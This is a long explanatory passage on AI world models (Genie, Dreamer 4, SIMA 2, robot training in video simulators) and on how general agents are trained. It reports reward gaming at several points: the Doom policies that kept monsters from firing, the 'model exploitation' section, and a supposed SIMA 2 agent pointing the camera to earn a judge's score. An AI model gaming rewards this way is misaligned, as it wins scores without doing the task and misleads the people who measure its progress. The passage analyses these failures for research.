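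This happens because there are so few codes. Two codes can't identify every position in the row, so a code is useful only if it describes a change that the decoder can apply to the frame it already has. With a million codes, the encoder could give each possible next frame its own code, and the decoder could ignore the past. The model would reproduce recorded videos very well, but a player who picked a code would land in an arbitrary scene instead of taking a step. A choice among Genie's eight codes carries at most three bits, while 920 tokens with 1,024 possible values each can carry up to 9,200.

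This argument has two gaps. First, the codes capture whichever unpredictable changes most affect the picture, and the player may not have caused them. An enemy's sudden jump is also hard to predict. Second, the formula doesn't require a code to mean the same thing in every scene. A code B that meant "right" in a forest and "left" in a cave would fit the formula equally well. One rule for all scenes is probably just easier for a network to learn.

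Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept the same meaning across different starting images, including photographs and children's sketches. They compare working out the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller. They also trained a separate model on videos of robot arms, without the recorded actions, and it learned codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

The best evidence that the codes keep their meaning from scene to scene came from CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training videos. The team used the latent action model to label videos of expert play with codes, and trained a policy to predict which code the expert would use. They then matched codes to real buttons using a small set of recordings that included the expert's key presses. With as few as 200 such examples, this policy solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's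 real actions. The matching step used no information about what was on the screen, so it could hardly have worked if the same code had meant different things in different scenes.

### Size, data and measured quality

Bruce and colleagues searched public videos for words related to platform games and found 55 million clips of 16 seconds each. Filtering left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours, from hundreds of games. Before building the full model, they trained dynamics models with 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each increase in size lowered the prediction error. The full model has 10.7 billion parameters, 10.1 billion of them in the dynamics model, and was trained on 256 of Google's AI chips.

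They measured image quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. Lower is better. For controllability, they devised a second measure:

$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat{x}_t)-\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat{x}'_t)$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, rises as a generated frame gets closer to the real frame $x_t$. The model generates $\hat{x}_t$ using codes inferred from the real video and $\hat{x}'_t$ using random codes. If the codes had no effect, the difference between the two frames' PSNRs would be about zero. The team used both measures to decide whether to give the latent action model raw pixels or the tokenizer's compressed tokens, testing smaller versions with 1 to 2.5 billion parameters.

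| Training videos | Input to the latent action model | FVD (lower is better) | Controllability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Pixels | 40.1 | 1.91 |
| Platform games | Tokens | 38.8 | 1.33 |
| Robot arms | Pixels | 136.4 | 2.07 |
| Robot arms | Tokens | 257.8 | 1.65 |

Pixels gave better control in both cases, perhaps because compression loses some of the movement. PSNR is logarithmic, so a score of 1.91 means random codes made the squared error about 55% larger. This shows that the codes matter, but the test is an easy one, because the model inferred the "correct" codes from the real next frame and the measure covers only four frames ahead.

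Genie 1 was far from usable as a game. It could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, which made it hard to keep a world consistent for longer. It also generated only about one frame per second, so one second of play at the training videos' speed took about ten seconds to produce.

DeepMind did not release the trained model or its data, but it described a small version that other researchers could run on a single chip. Naser Kazemi, Nedko Savov and colleagues built on that description in *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) and published an open implementation called GenieRedux. They repeated the CoinRun case study and found that an agent acting at random sees too little of the game to provide good training data, so they collected data with an agent trained by RL instead. They also built GenieRedux-G, a variant that receives the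 agent's real actions instead of inferring them. With the RL agent's data, this variant produced better images and better control. Latent actions make it possible to use unlabeled video, but real action labels are still useful when they are available.

### What changed in Genie 2, 3 and 4

| | Genie 1 (2024) | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
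| Starting point | Image | Image | Text or image | Text, image or both |
| Controls | Eight learned codes | Keyboard and mouse | Movement controls, plus text that triggers events | Keyboard, plus text that changes events, weather or camera |
| Picture | 160 by 90 pixels, 2D | 360p, 3D | 720p, 3D | 720p, 3D |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames per second | 24 frames per second |
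| Sound | No | No | No | Yes |

With the move to 3D worlds, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) switched to a latent diffusion model. One network compresses each frame, and a large transformer generates the next frame in compressed form from the earlier ones and the player's action. Diffusion models generally generate outputs by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To strengthen the effect of the player's action, Genie 2 uses the same guidance technique that helped SIMA 1 follow instructions.

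Genie 2 could also redraw parts of the world as they were before when they came back into view. This was nearly impossible for Genie 1, which had only 1.6 seconds of history. DeepMind's published examples came from the slower, full-quality model. A faster version ran in real time but looked worse.

Genie 3 was the first general world model to run in real time at 720p and a steady 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. It also introduced "promptable world events", which let a user change the world by typing while moving through it. It still predicted one frame at a time from what came before and the latest action. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder calls Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model", because a classic video generator produces the whole clip at once, so a player can't intervene.

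Raia Hadsell, Diego Rivas and Hang Qi announced the current version in *Genie 4: A new generation of world simulation* on 27 October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it was Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, and that only selected testers could use it at first. Three weeks later, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it. Developers gained access the next day.

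Genie 4 also relies on other models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how things look and behave in the real world, while other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan what should happen as the world changes. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) names Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model behind the simulations. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed each step to Genie 4 as a text caption as Genie generated the scene. Events that unfold over many seconds are hard for a model that works frame by frame, and a written plan gives it something stable to follow. Some of what happens in a Genie 4 world therefore comes from a language model's plan rather than from patterns learned by predicting video.

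Over a fast connection, Genie 4 takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press and one to two seconds to respond to a typed change. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), which also gives a price of about $6.05 per minute of generated video. A lag of a third of a second is tolerable for walking around a landscape but would spoil most action games.

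Google DeepMind has published much less about these later models than about Genie 1. Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers* notes that no research paper accompanied Genie 2. Genie 2 responds to real keys, but DeepMind has not explained how it learned what each key does. It may have trained on recordings with key presses, or it may have learned latent actions first and matched them to keys afterwards, as in the CoinRun test. For Genie 4, the company does not appear to have published the parameter count, training data, architecture or any scores comparable to those for Genie 1. Outsiders can therefore only infer how much of Genie 1's method the later models still use.

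### How long a world lasts

Published figures for how long these worlds last seem to conflict. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction, whereas gen-ai.news reports that the maximum has risen from one minute to roughly two. Genie 3 supposedly ran for several minutes.

Genie 4 sessions can last two minutes, but the model works well for only about one. According to 凤凰网, Google's developer documentation says that every session ends at 120 seconds and that objects and scenery stay most consistent in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

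DeepMind says Genie 3 can run for several minutes before visible errors appear, compared with a theoretical maximum of 60 seconds for Genie 2, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*. But Google limited each world to 60 seconds when it released Genie 3 to the public through an app called Project Genie, and the reported doubling appears to compare Genie 4 with that limit. In November 2026, Google raised the Genie 3 limit to three minutes, as overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports, so Genie 3 now allows longer sessions than Genie 4.

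Quality can decline well before a session ends. Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford University, used Genie 3 to recreate a scene from the 1930s American Dust Bowl and found that the space stayed coherent for about the first 30 seconds. Even a three-minute world is far too short for missions like those ByteDance's Lumine completed.

Genie 4 generates each frame from a rolling window of recent history and builds no lasting 3D scene, according to 凤凰网, and a user cannot return to a world after the session ends. A game engine, by contrast, stores the position of every object, whether or not a player can see it. Without such a record, Genie 4's worlds become inconsistent, and small errors in one frame become part of the input for the next. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects can drift or change, especially in long sessions, after several complicated text edits, or when the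 user moves around a lot.

The company lists other weaknesses. Genie 4 has trouble simulating several independent agents that interact with one another and with the user. It cannot reproduce real places exactly, its sound is not always accurate, and it often produces legible text only when the opening description contains that text. The limit on text would matter to an agent like SIMA 2, which worked out how to use an unfamiliar tool by reading on-screen text.

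### Plausible pictures and correct consequences

Suppose a player pushes a cup off a table, looks away and then looks back. A broken cup on the floor, an unbroken one or a bare floor would all look believable. Training on video teaches a model which images tend to follow others, and all three outcomes may be common enough in its data that it could generate any of them. A simulator is useful for learning about consequences only if it shows the outcome that the push would cause.

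*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) raises the same question with a castle that has gained a tower by the time the visitor returns. Each view of the castle may be excellent, but the world is inconsistent. DeepMind's outtakes from Genie 2 include a garden in which a ghost appears while the player does nothing, and a snowboarder who abandons the board and starts doing parkour. Both would pass as video game footage, but neither follows from the player's actions.

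Measures such as FVD can miss this kind of error because they measure how closely generated videos resemble real ones as a group. Checking the consequences of an action is also harder than checking appearance. Genie 2 can start from one frame and show what happens if the player goes left and what happens if the player goes right, but a recorded video contains only one of these. A researcher can see the other in an ordinary game by reloading a saved position, but a world generated from a painting has no correct outcome to compare with.

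One sample prompt for Genie 4 asks for a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. If the sparks appear, this shows that the model follows instructions, but not that the liquid would really cause them.

Researchers have tested the physical accuracy of video generators, which are closely related to Genie but offer no controls. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real events involving subjects such as falling objects, liquids, magnets and mirrors. They gave each model the beginning of a video, had it generate the next five seconds, and compared where, when and how much things moved with what the camera had recorded. They filmed each event twice, and a score of 100% meant that the generated videos matched the real ones as closely as the two real recordings matched each other.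 The best model scored below 30%. Realism did not predict accuracy. OpenAI's Sora produced the videos hardest to tell from real ones but had one of the lowest physics scores.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulations of simple shapes that obeyed known laws of motion. The models predicted movement almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos, but failed outside it. Larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule, and they gave more weight to colour than to shape. For example, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

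Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to Genie 4. Adding Gemini's reasoning may also have helped with this problem. But the difference the studies measured still applies to any model trained to match video. Google DeepMind describes Genie 4's sequences of cause and effect as "plausible", but it does not appear to have published a test of whether they are correct. An agent that trains in such a world, as SIMA agents have begun to do, could also learn the world's mistakes.

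## Can agents learn inside generated worlds?

Agents can learn inside generated worlds, and some of what they learn carries over to real games and robots. The clearest successes come from world models fitted to one game or one robot. Results from general-purpose models such as Genie are more limited and mostly involve navigating to an object.

### Practising, testing and planning

Suppose a robot has to put a brush in a bowl. It could practise inside a world model, attempting the task thousands of times while training adjusts its policy. Engineers could also use the model to test the robot, keeping the policy fixed and counting how often it succeeds. Or the robot could use the model to plan, predicting the results of several possible movements and then making the one that looks best.

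A generated world can be useful for testing policies even if every success rate comes out too low, as long as better policies still score higher. One over-optimistic prediction can mislead a planner, but the planner can check the real result after each movement and plan again. Training inside a generated world requires the most accurate model, because it pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward there, including behaviour that works only because of the model's errors.

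In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the resulting policy also worked in the real game. But some policies moved in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable.

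Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the idea further in a series of agents called Dreamer. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds in Minecraft without human data, but it had to keep playing the real game to improve its model. The fourth version trains without playing the real game.

### How Dreamer 4 trains

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 the task of getting diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. They had robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world can be slow and dangerous. The recordings included every key press and mouse movement from the 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid for in its VPT project.

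Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video. One network compresses the frames, and a transformer predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions. Together they have two billion parameters.

The team then turns this world model into an agent by adding outputs for the next action and reward. They use the events logged in the recordings to define 20 tasks, each with a reward for completing it. The action output, or policy, learns to imitate players who completed the task. The reward output, or reward model, learns to recognise success from the video.

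In the last stage, the world model takes the place of the game. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the reward model scores it. This repeats to produce an imagined stretch of play. Another output estimates the reward still to come, so the policy can learn about results beyond the end of that stretch. The training target for this estimate is

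$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\,c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the estimate of future reward, and $\gamma=0.997$ is the discount factor. The flag $c_t$ is 0 if the attempt has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the imagined play gets relative to the estimate. If $R_t$ is at least as high as $v_t$, training makes the chosen action more likely, and otherwise less likely. The update uses only the sign of this difference, so a task with large rewards cannot dominate the others. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation, much as in VPT.

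Two design choices keep the imagined games from becoming too easy. The part of the network that predicts video is not given the agent's task as input. If it were, it might learn that players looking for a diamond tend to find one, and generate a diamond regardless of what the agent did. The team also trained this part on ordinary play rather than on selected successes.

### Seven diamonds in a thousand games

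Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 real games of Minecraft. Each lasted an hour and began in a random world, with the agent carrying no items.

| Agent | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours of web video, plus the paid recordings | Sticks in 53% of games, and occasionally stone or iron |
| Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, fine-tuned to play | Selected parts of the paid recordings | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
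| Dreamer 4 | The paid recordings | Stone pickaxe in over 90%, iron pickaxe in 29%, diamonds in 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. It did so in seven games out of 1,000, so the method can work but is far from reliable. VPT had found diamonds in almost 20% of much shorter games after reinforcement learning, but that training took about 194,000 hours of play in the real game.

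Dreamer 4's team says it used 100 times less data than VPT's imitation agent, but that figure seems to include all the web video OpenAI collected. OpenAI filtered the video down to about 70,000 hours before training its policy, which would make the ratio nearer 28. Dreamer 4 was also given a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond, which VPT's agent did not have.

Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice is a fairer way to judge what the practice added. The practice raised success rates and helped the agent reach each item sooner, with larger gains for harder items. The world model was also useful before any practice. A policy that imitated players did better when it started from the weights of the world model, which had learned to predict Minecraft video, than from those of Gemma 3, which had trained on far more data from the web at large.

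The practice probably worked because the model gets Minecraft's rules mostly right. When a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 were possible, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

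Dreamer 4 fits part of the older forecast, since it improved by seeking reward in a simulated world. But it started with a simulated world, a policy and a reward model that were all learned from recordings of people.

### How many action labels does an agent need?

Dreamer 4's training video came with a record of every key press, which most video lacks. Hafner and colleagues therefore retrained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. They compared its predictions with those of a model given every action and a model given none. The 100 hours of actions provided 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. Supplying actions for only ten hours provided more than half of the benefit.

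The controls also carried over to places the model knew only from video. The team gave it actions for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but not for the Nether, an underworld of lava, or the End, a realm of yellow blocks and black towers. In those two places, the model still got about three quarters of the benefit of a full set of actions.

Genie 1 learned its controls from video with no recorded actions. In the CoinRun experiment, Bruce and colleagues used these controls to train an agent from unlabelled videos of an expert and as few as 200 labelled examples.

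The CoinRun agent learned by imitation, with Genie supplying the missing labels. It never practised in a world generated by Genie, and it received no reward. Bruce and colleagues suggest that the method could provide unlimited data for training general agents. But CoinRun is a simple 2D game that closely resembles Genie's training videos, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for robots or complex 3D games.

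### SIMA 2's practice loop

SIMA 2, DeepMind's Gemini-based game agent, learned mostly from human play. To let it improve in new games without more recordings, the SIMA Team built a loop in which Gemini models supply both the tasks and the rewards:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and writes an instruction that it judges achievable, such as "Gather the berries".
2. SIMA 2 tries to carry it out.
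3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. Unnecessary actions lower the score.
4. The attempt and its score go into a dataset, and SIMA 2 trains on it. The improved agent then goes back to collect more attempts.

The model that sets the tasks also receives the scores, so it can assign more practice in skills where SIMA 2 scores poorly. The team used a small set of examples to adjust the scoring instructions until the results agreed with people's judgments about which of two attempts was better.

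The team first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. ASKA is an ordinary commercial game, so this experiment did not test learning in a generated world. The team measured the agent's progress on a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them at first, but after several rounds of practice it passed the success mark on all of them. Its average score was then higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. It had learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as a rain collector, and to put out a campfire.

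The team then let Gemini choose the tasks, asking it for skills that would help the agent progress through ASKA. The game's crafting menu was unlike those in SIMA 2's training games, and the agent learned to use it only after Gemini had focused the tasks on it. When a person then directed the trained agent through the early stages, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

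### From city streets to red mushrooms

The SIMA Team next ran the same loop in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 could already walk to landmarks in such worlds, although it had trained only in games and research simulations. The team had the agent practise in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and kept natural landscapes for testing.

Scores rose on nearly all urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. It had therefore learned something more general than the layout of particular streets. *SIMA 2* calls this the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

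Most of these tasks involved only navigation, which is the easiest kind to practise in Genie 3 because the scenery only needs to stay roughly in place for a short time. Cooking or repairing a machine would require objects to behave correctly when handled. Hafner and colleagues point out that Genie 3 offers camera movement and a single "interact" button, so an agent could not have learned Minecraft's crafting in it.

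The way the team measured progress is a bigger weakness, because the Gemini model that rewarded SIMA 2 during practice also produced the scores that showed improvement. If that model tends to give high scores to attempts that end with the camera pointing at the right object, the agent could learn to point the camera there and score higher even if it hadn't done what the user wanted. The ASKA experiment is partly protected from this because the game records whether a shelter exists, but a Genie world keeps no such record. The evidence would be much stronger if people judged the natural-landscape attempts without knowing which agent had made them.

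The later Genie 4 has not yet changed this. Google DeepMind lists creating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as one of the model's possible future uses.

### Testing robots in a video model

Generated worlds are especially attractive for robots because mistakes by real robots can do damage, and the results are straightforward to check against reality. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a world model only for testing. They fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, the model generated what the robot's four cameras would show. The robot's policy used the generated pictures to choose its next movements, and the process repeated for eight seconds. People watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

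The team tested eight versions of DeepMind's robot policy this way and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although its success rates were too low. To measure errors in ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\big|R_i-R_j\big|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big]$$

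$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. A simulator that ranked all three correctly would score 0, even if its predictions were all much too low, as they are here.

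The team also used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training, then built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The MMRV for this comparison was 0.06. The videos also helped explain failures, such as when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana instead.

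A simulator can also reveal dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. However, the simulator had trouble with small objects and with contact between objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

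DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 with robots, having Gemini 4 Argon write a plan that guides the simulation. The company calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but does not appear to have published how any robot performed in the real world afterwards. The experiment shows that Genie can depict a planned task, but not yet that a robot can learn the task in the simulation.

### Training robots in a video model

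Several groups went further in 2026 and trained robot policies in world models. *World-Gymnast* (2026) does this because human demonstrations are expensive and conventional simulators differ too much from reality for tasks that involve handling objects. A world model trained on real robot video might avoid both problems. The policy practises in generated video, and a vision-language model supplies the reward, much as Gemini does for SIMA 2.

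In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model raised policies' average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gains varied by task. Success rose from 22% to 68% on a task with a laptop, while a task with a toy duck started at 95% and reached 100%.

How much a robot gains depends on the accuracy of the model, as two other experiments showed by comparing practice in different models:

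- In *GroundedDream* (2026), practice in a standard world model improved success on a real two-armed robot by 8 percentage points. After the researchers had corrected how the model handled physical movement, practice in it improved success by 20 points.
- In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), policies practised either in WorldSync, a model designed to follow the robot's actions closely, or in an earlier model called Ctrl-World. WorldSync improved the robot on all four real tasks. Practice in Ctrl-World brought no improvement, or made the robot worse, on two of them.

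These experiments are small. The comparison between WorldSync and Ctrl-World used 25 trials for each success rate, so the gaps of 12 to 24 points amount to three to six trials per task. One such gap could easily be chance, but WorldSync did better on all four tasks, which is less likely to be chance. Several groups found the same pattern, which makes the general finding more convincing than any single result.

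Generated worlds currently supplement a robot's real experience but do not replace it. All of these robots began by imitating demonstrations, and the world models needed data from the specific robot being trained. *WorldSample* (2026) found that a pretrained video model predicted its robot's world poorly. Fine-tuning it on human demonstrations helped only a little, because people rarely make the mistakes that a learning robot makes. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures and recoveries, worked better. Alternating between real and generated practice produced an average success rate of 82% on five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an existing method for RL on real robots. On two of the tasks, the combined method also needed a third to a half less real practice.

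### How practice in a generated world goes wrong

The policies that stopped Doom's monsters from firing are an example of what researchers call model exploitation. According to *RENEW* (2026), it happens when a policy finds places where the model is wrong and uses them to earn high rewards that it could not earn in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal version. Let $J(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ would really earn and $\hat J(\pi)$ the reward it would earn in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

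$$\hat J(\pi_1)>\hat J(\pi_2)\quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi_1)<J(\pi_2)$$

Training in the model would then favour the worse policy. The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large range of policies, some such pair almost always exists unless the model is perfect. The practical risk is smaller than this suggests, because the proof does not show that training will find such a pair. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a length of time within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem.

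*VLAW* (2026) notes that world models for robots tend to be over-optimistic because most of their training videos show successes. If a model is trained on a thousand videos of cups being picked up and hardly any of cups being dropped, it may show a cup rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed. A robot practising in that model is then rewarded for a sloppy grasp. To correct this, *VLAW* runs the policy on the real robot, labels each attempt as a success or failure, and fine-tunes the world model on both.

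The reward model can be wrong too. An agent that can no longer raise its score by doing the task better may find attempts that look successful on video but are not. Neither a better world model nor longer practice would prevent this. Some teams discard doubtful attempts. In one simulated task, researchers comparing WorldSync and Ctrl-World generated 3,000 attempts per round with each model, and their filters for progress and consistency kept only 323 to 553 of them.

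Errors also accumulate from frame to frame. Suppose each frame has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a mistake that matters, such as a tool disappearing. At 24 frames per second, the chance of getting through ten seconds without a mistake is $0.999^{240}$, or about 79%. For a full minute it is $0.999^{1440}$, or about 24%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why a model that looks excellent in a short clip can be poorly suited to practising a long task.

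Current models support only short sessions. The Veo simulator ran for eight seconds at a time, and Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction. An agent could practise opening a door in that time, but not running a household. Dreamer 4 partly avoids this limit by starting its practice from many different moments in the recordings and estimating the reward beyond the end of each imagined sequence. This works only if someone has already recorded the later stages of the task.

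### Must a general agent contain a world model?

An agent trained without a separate world model might still need to learn how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent meeting a precise definition of generality must do so.

Their proof concerns environments with a finite number of states. Each action in each state has some probability $p$ of leading to any given next state. A goal is a series of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent counts as general if, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

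$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)$$

With $\delta=0.1$, for instance, the agent must do at least 90% as well as the best possible policy. Given such an agent, a researcher can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each of these transition probabilities just by setting it goals and watching what it does. The error is at most

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

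For a transition that happens half the time, with $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can go left and win if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next ten pulls, or go right and win if it opens more than $k$ times. Going right wins 65% of the time when $k$ is 6, and going left wins 62% of the time when $k$ is 7. An agent that always takes the better bet will therefore switch from right to left at 7. From that switch, an observer can infer, without looking inside the network, that the agent's policy contains the information that the door opens about 70% of the time.

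The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only the immediate result of each action. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, that its choices involve no randomness, and that the environment's rules never change. Real robots and game-playing agents violate at least the first assumption.

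*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds, with somewhat weaker guarantees, for agents that choose at random and for environments they can only partly see, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly. The paper also shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

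A more serious objection is that the theorem requires the agent to do well at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent's fixed policy is not optimal, some sufficiently long goal will push its failure rate above any chosen limit. They argue that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so their world models are accurate only in places. An agent that shops online needs to know what the checkout button does but can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. The paper also proves a version of the theorem for single transitions, showing that an agent that does well at goals that depend on one transition must have accurate knowledge of that transition.

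Their objection limits the theorem without refuting it, because Richens and colleagues consider goals only up to a fixed depth, and the proof requires an agent to succeed at only a small set of these. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states, and their method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even when the agents failed completely at some goals. But "general agents contain world models" is safest as a claim about the parts of the world where an agent is competent.

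Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that training a policy directly does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. This follows if one accepts their definition of generality, but it does not imply that developers should build a separate world model like Dreamer's or Genie's. The theorem shows that the policy contains information about how the world works, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It applies however the agent was trained, so an agent that learned only from reward, as the older forecast expected, would also have to acquire a world model.

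## Do today's most general AI agents descend from game-playing agents?

The most general agents of late 2026 are language models that developers have trained to act. They write software, operate computers and do research, and most of their knowledge comes from text and images rather than games. The last stage of their training, in which they attempt tasks and learn from a score, draws much more on game research.

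### Two lines of agents

One line of development runs from the Atari agents through Gato to SIMA. The other began with language models that could only continue text. Developers trained these models to hold conversations, then to reason through problems at length, and then to use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. DeepMind has since joined the two lines by building SIMA 2 on Gemini.

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid work such agents can do. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare each result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

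| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out in 2025 | 2.5% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic), July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the others from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The figures mean that successes rose from six to about 99 out of 240 projects in roughly a year. Better models account for only part of the July increase, because the Center had also improved the software that connects the models to their tools.

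Fable 5.2 also does well on tasks closer to those of the game-playing line of agents. Anthropic reports that it scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests computer use, and 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, which uses simulated robots. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6% on RoboDojo Sim.

Nobody appears to have tried SIMA 2 on freelance projects, and DeepMind did not design it for them. The case for the language-model line therefore rests on the range of work its agents can do, not on a direct comparison with SIMA 2.

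That range still has limits. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In November, the research group Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

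### How a language model learns from reward

The leading companies publish little about how they train their current agents. The best-documented case of large-scale RL on a language model is still *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They applied RL without first training it on worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero.

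Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a question, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes 16 separate attempts. Each attempt contains some reasoning and then a final answer.
2. A simple program scores every attempt. It gives one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases.
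3. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
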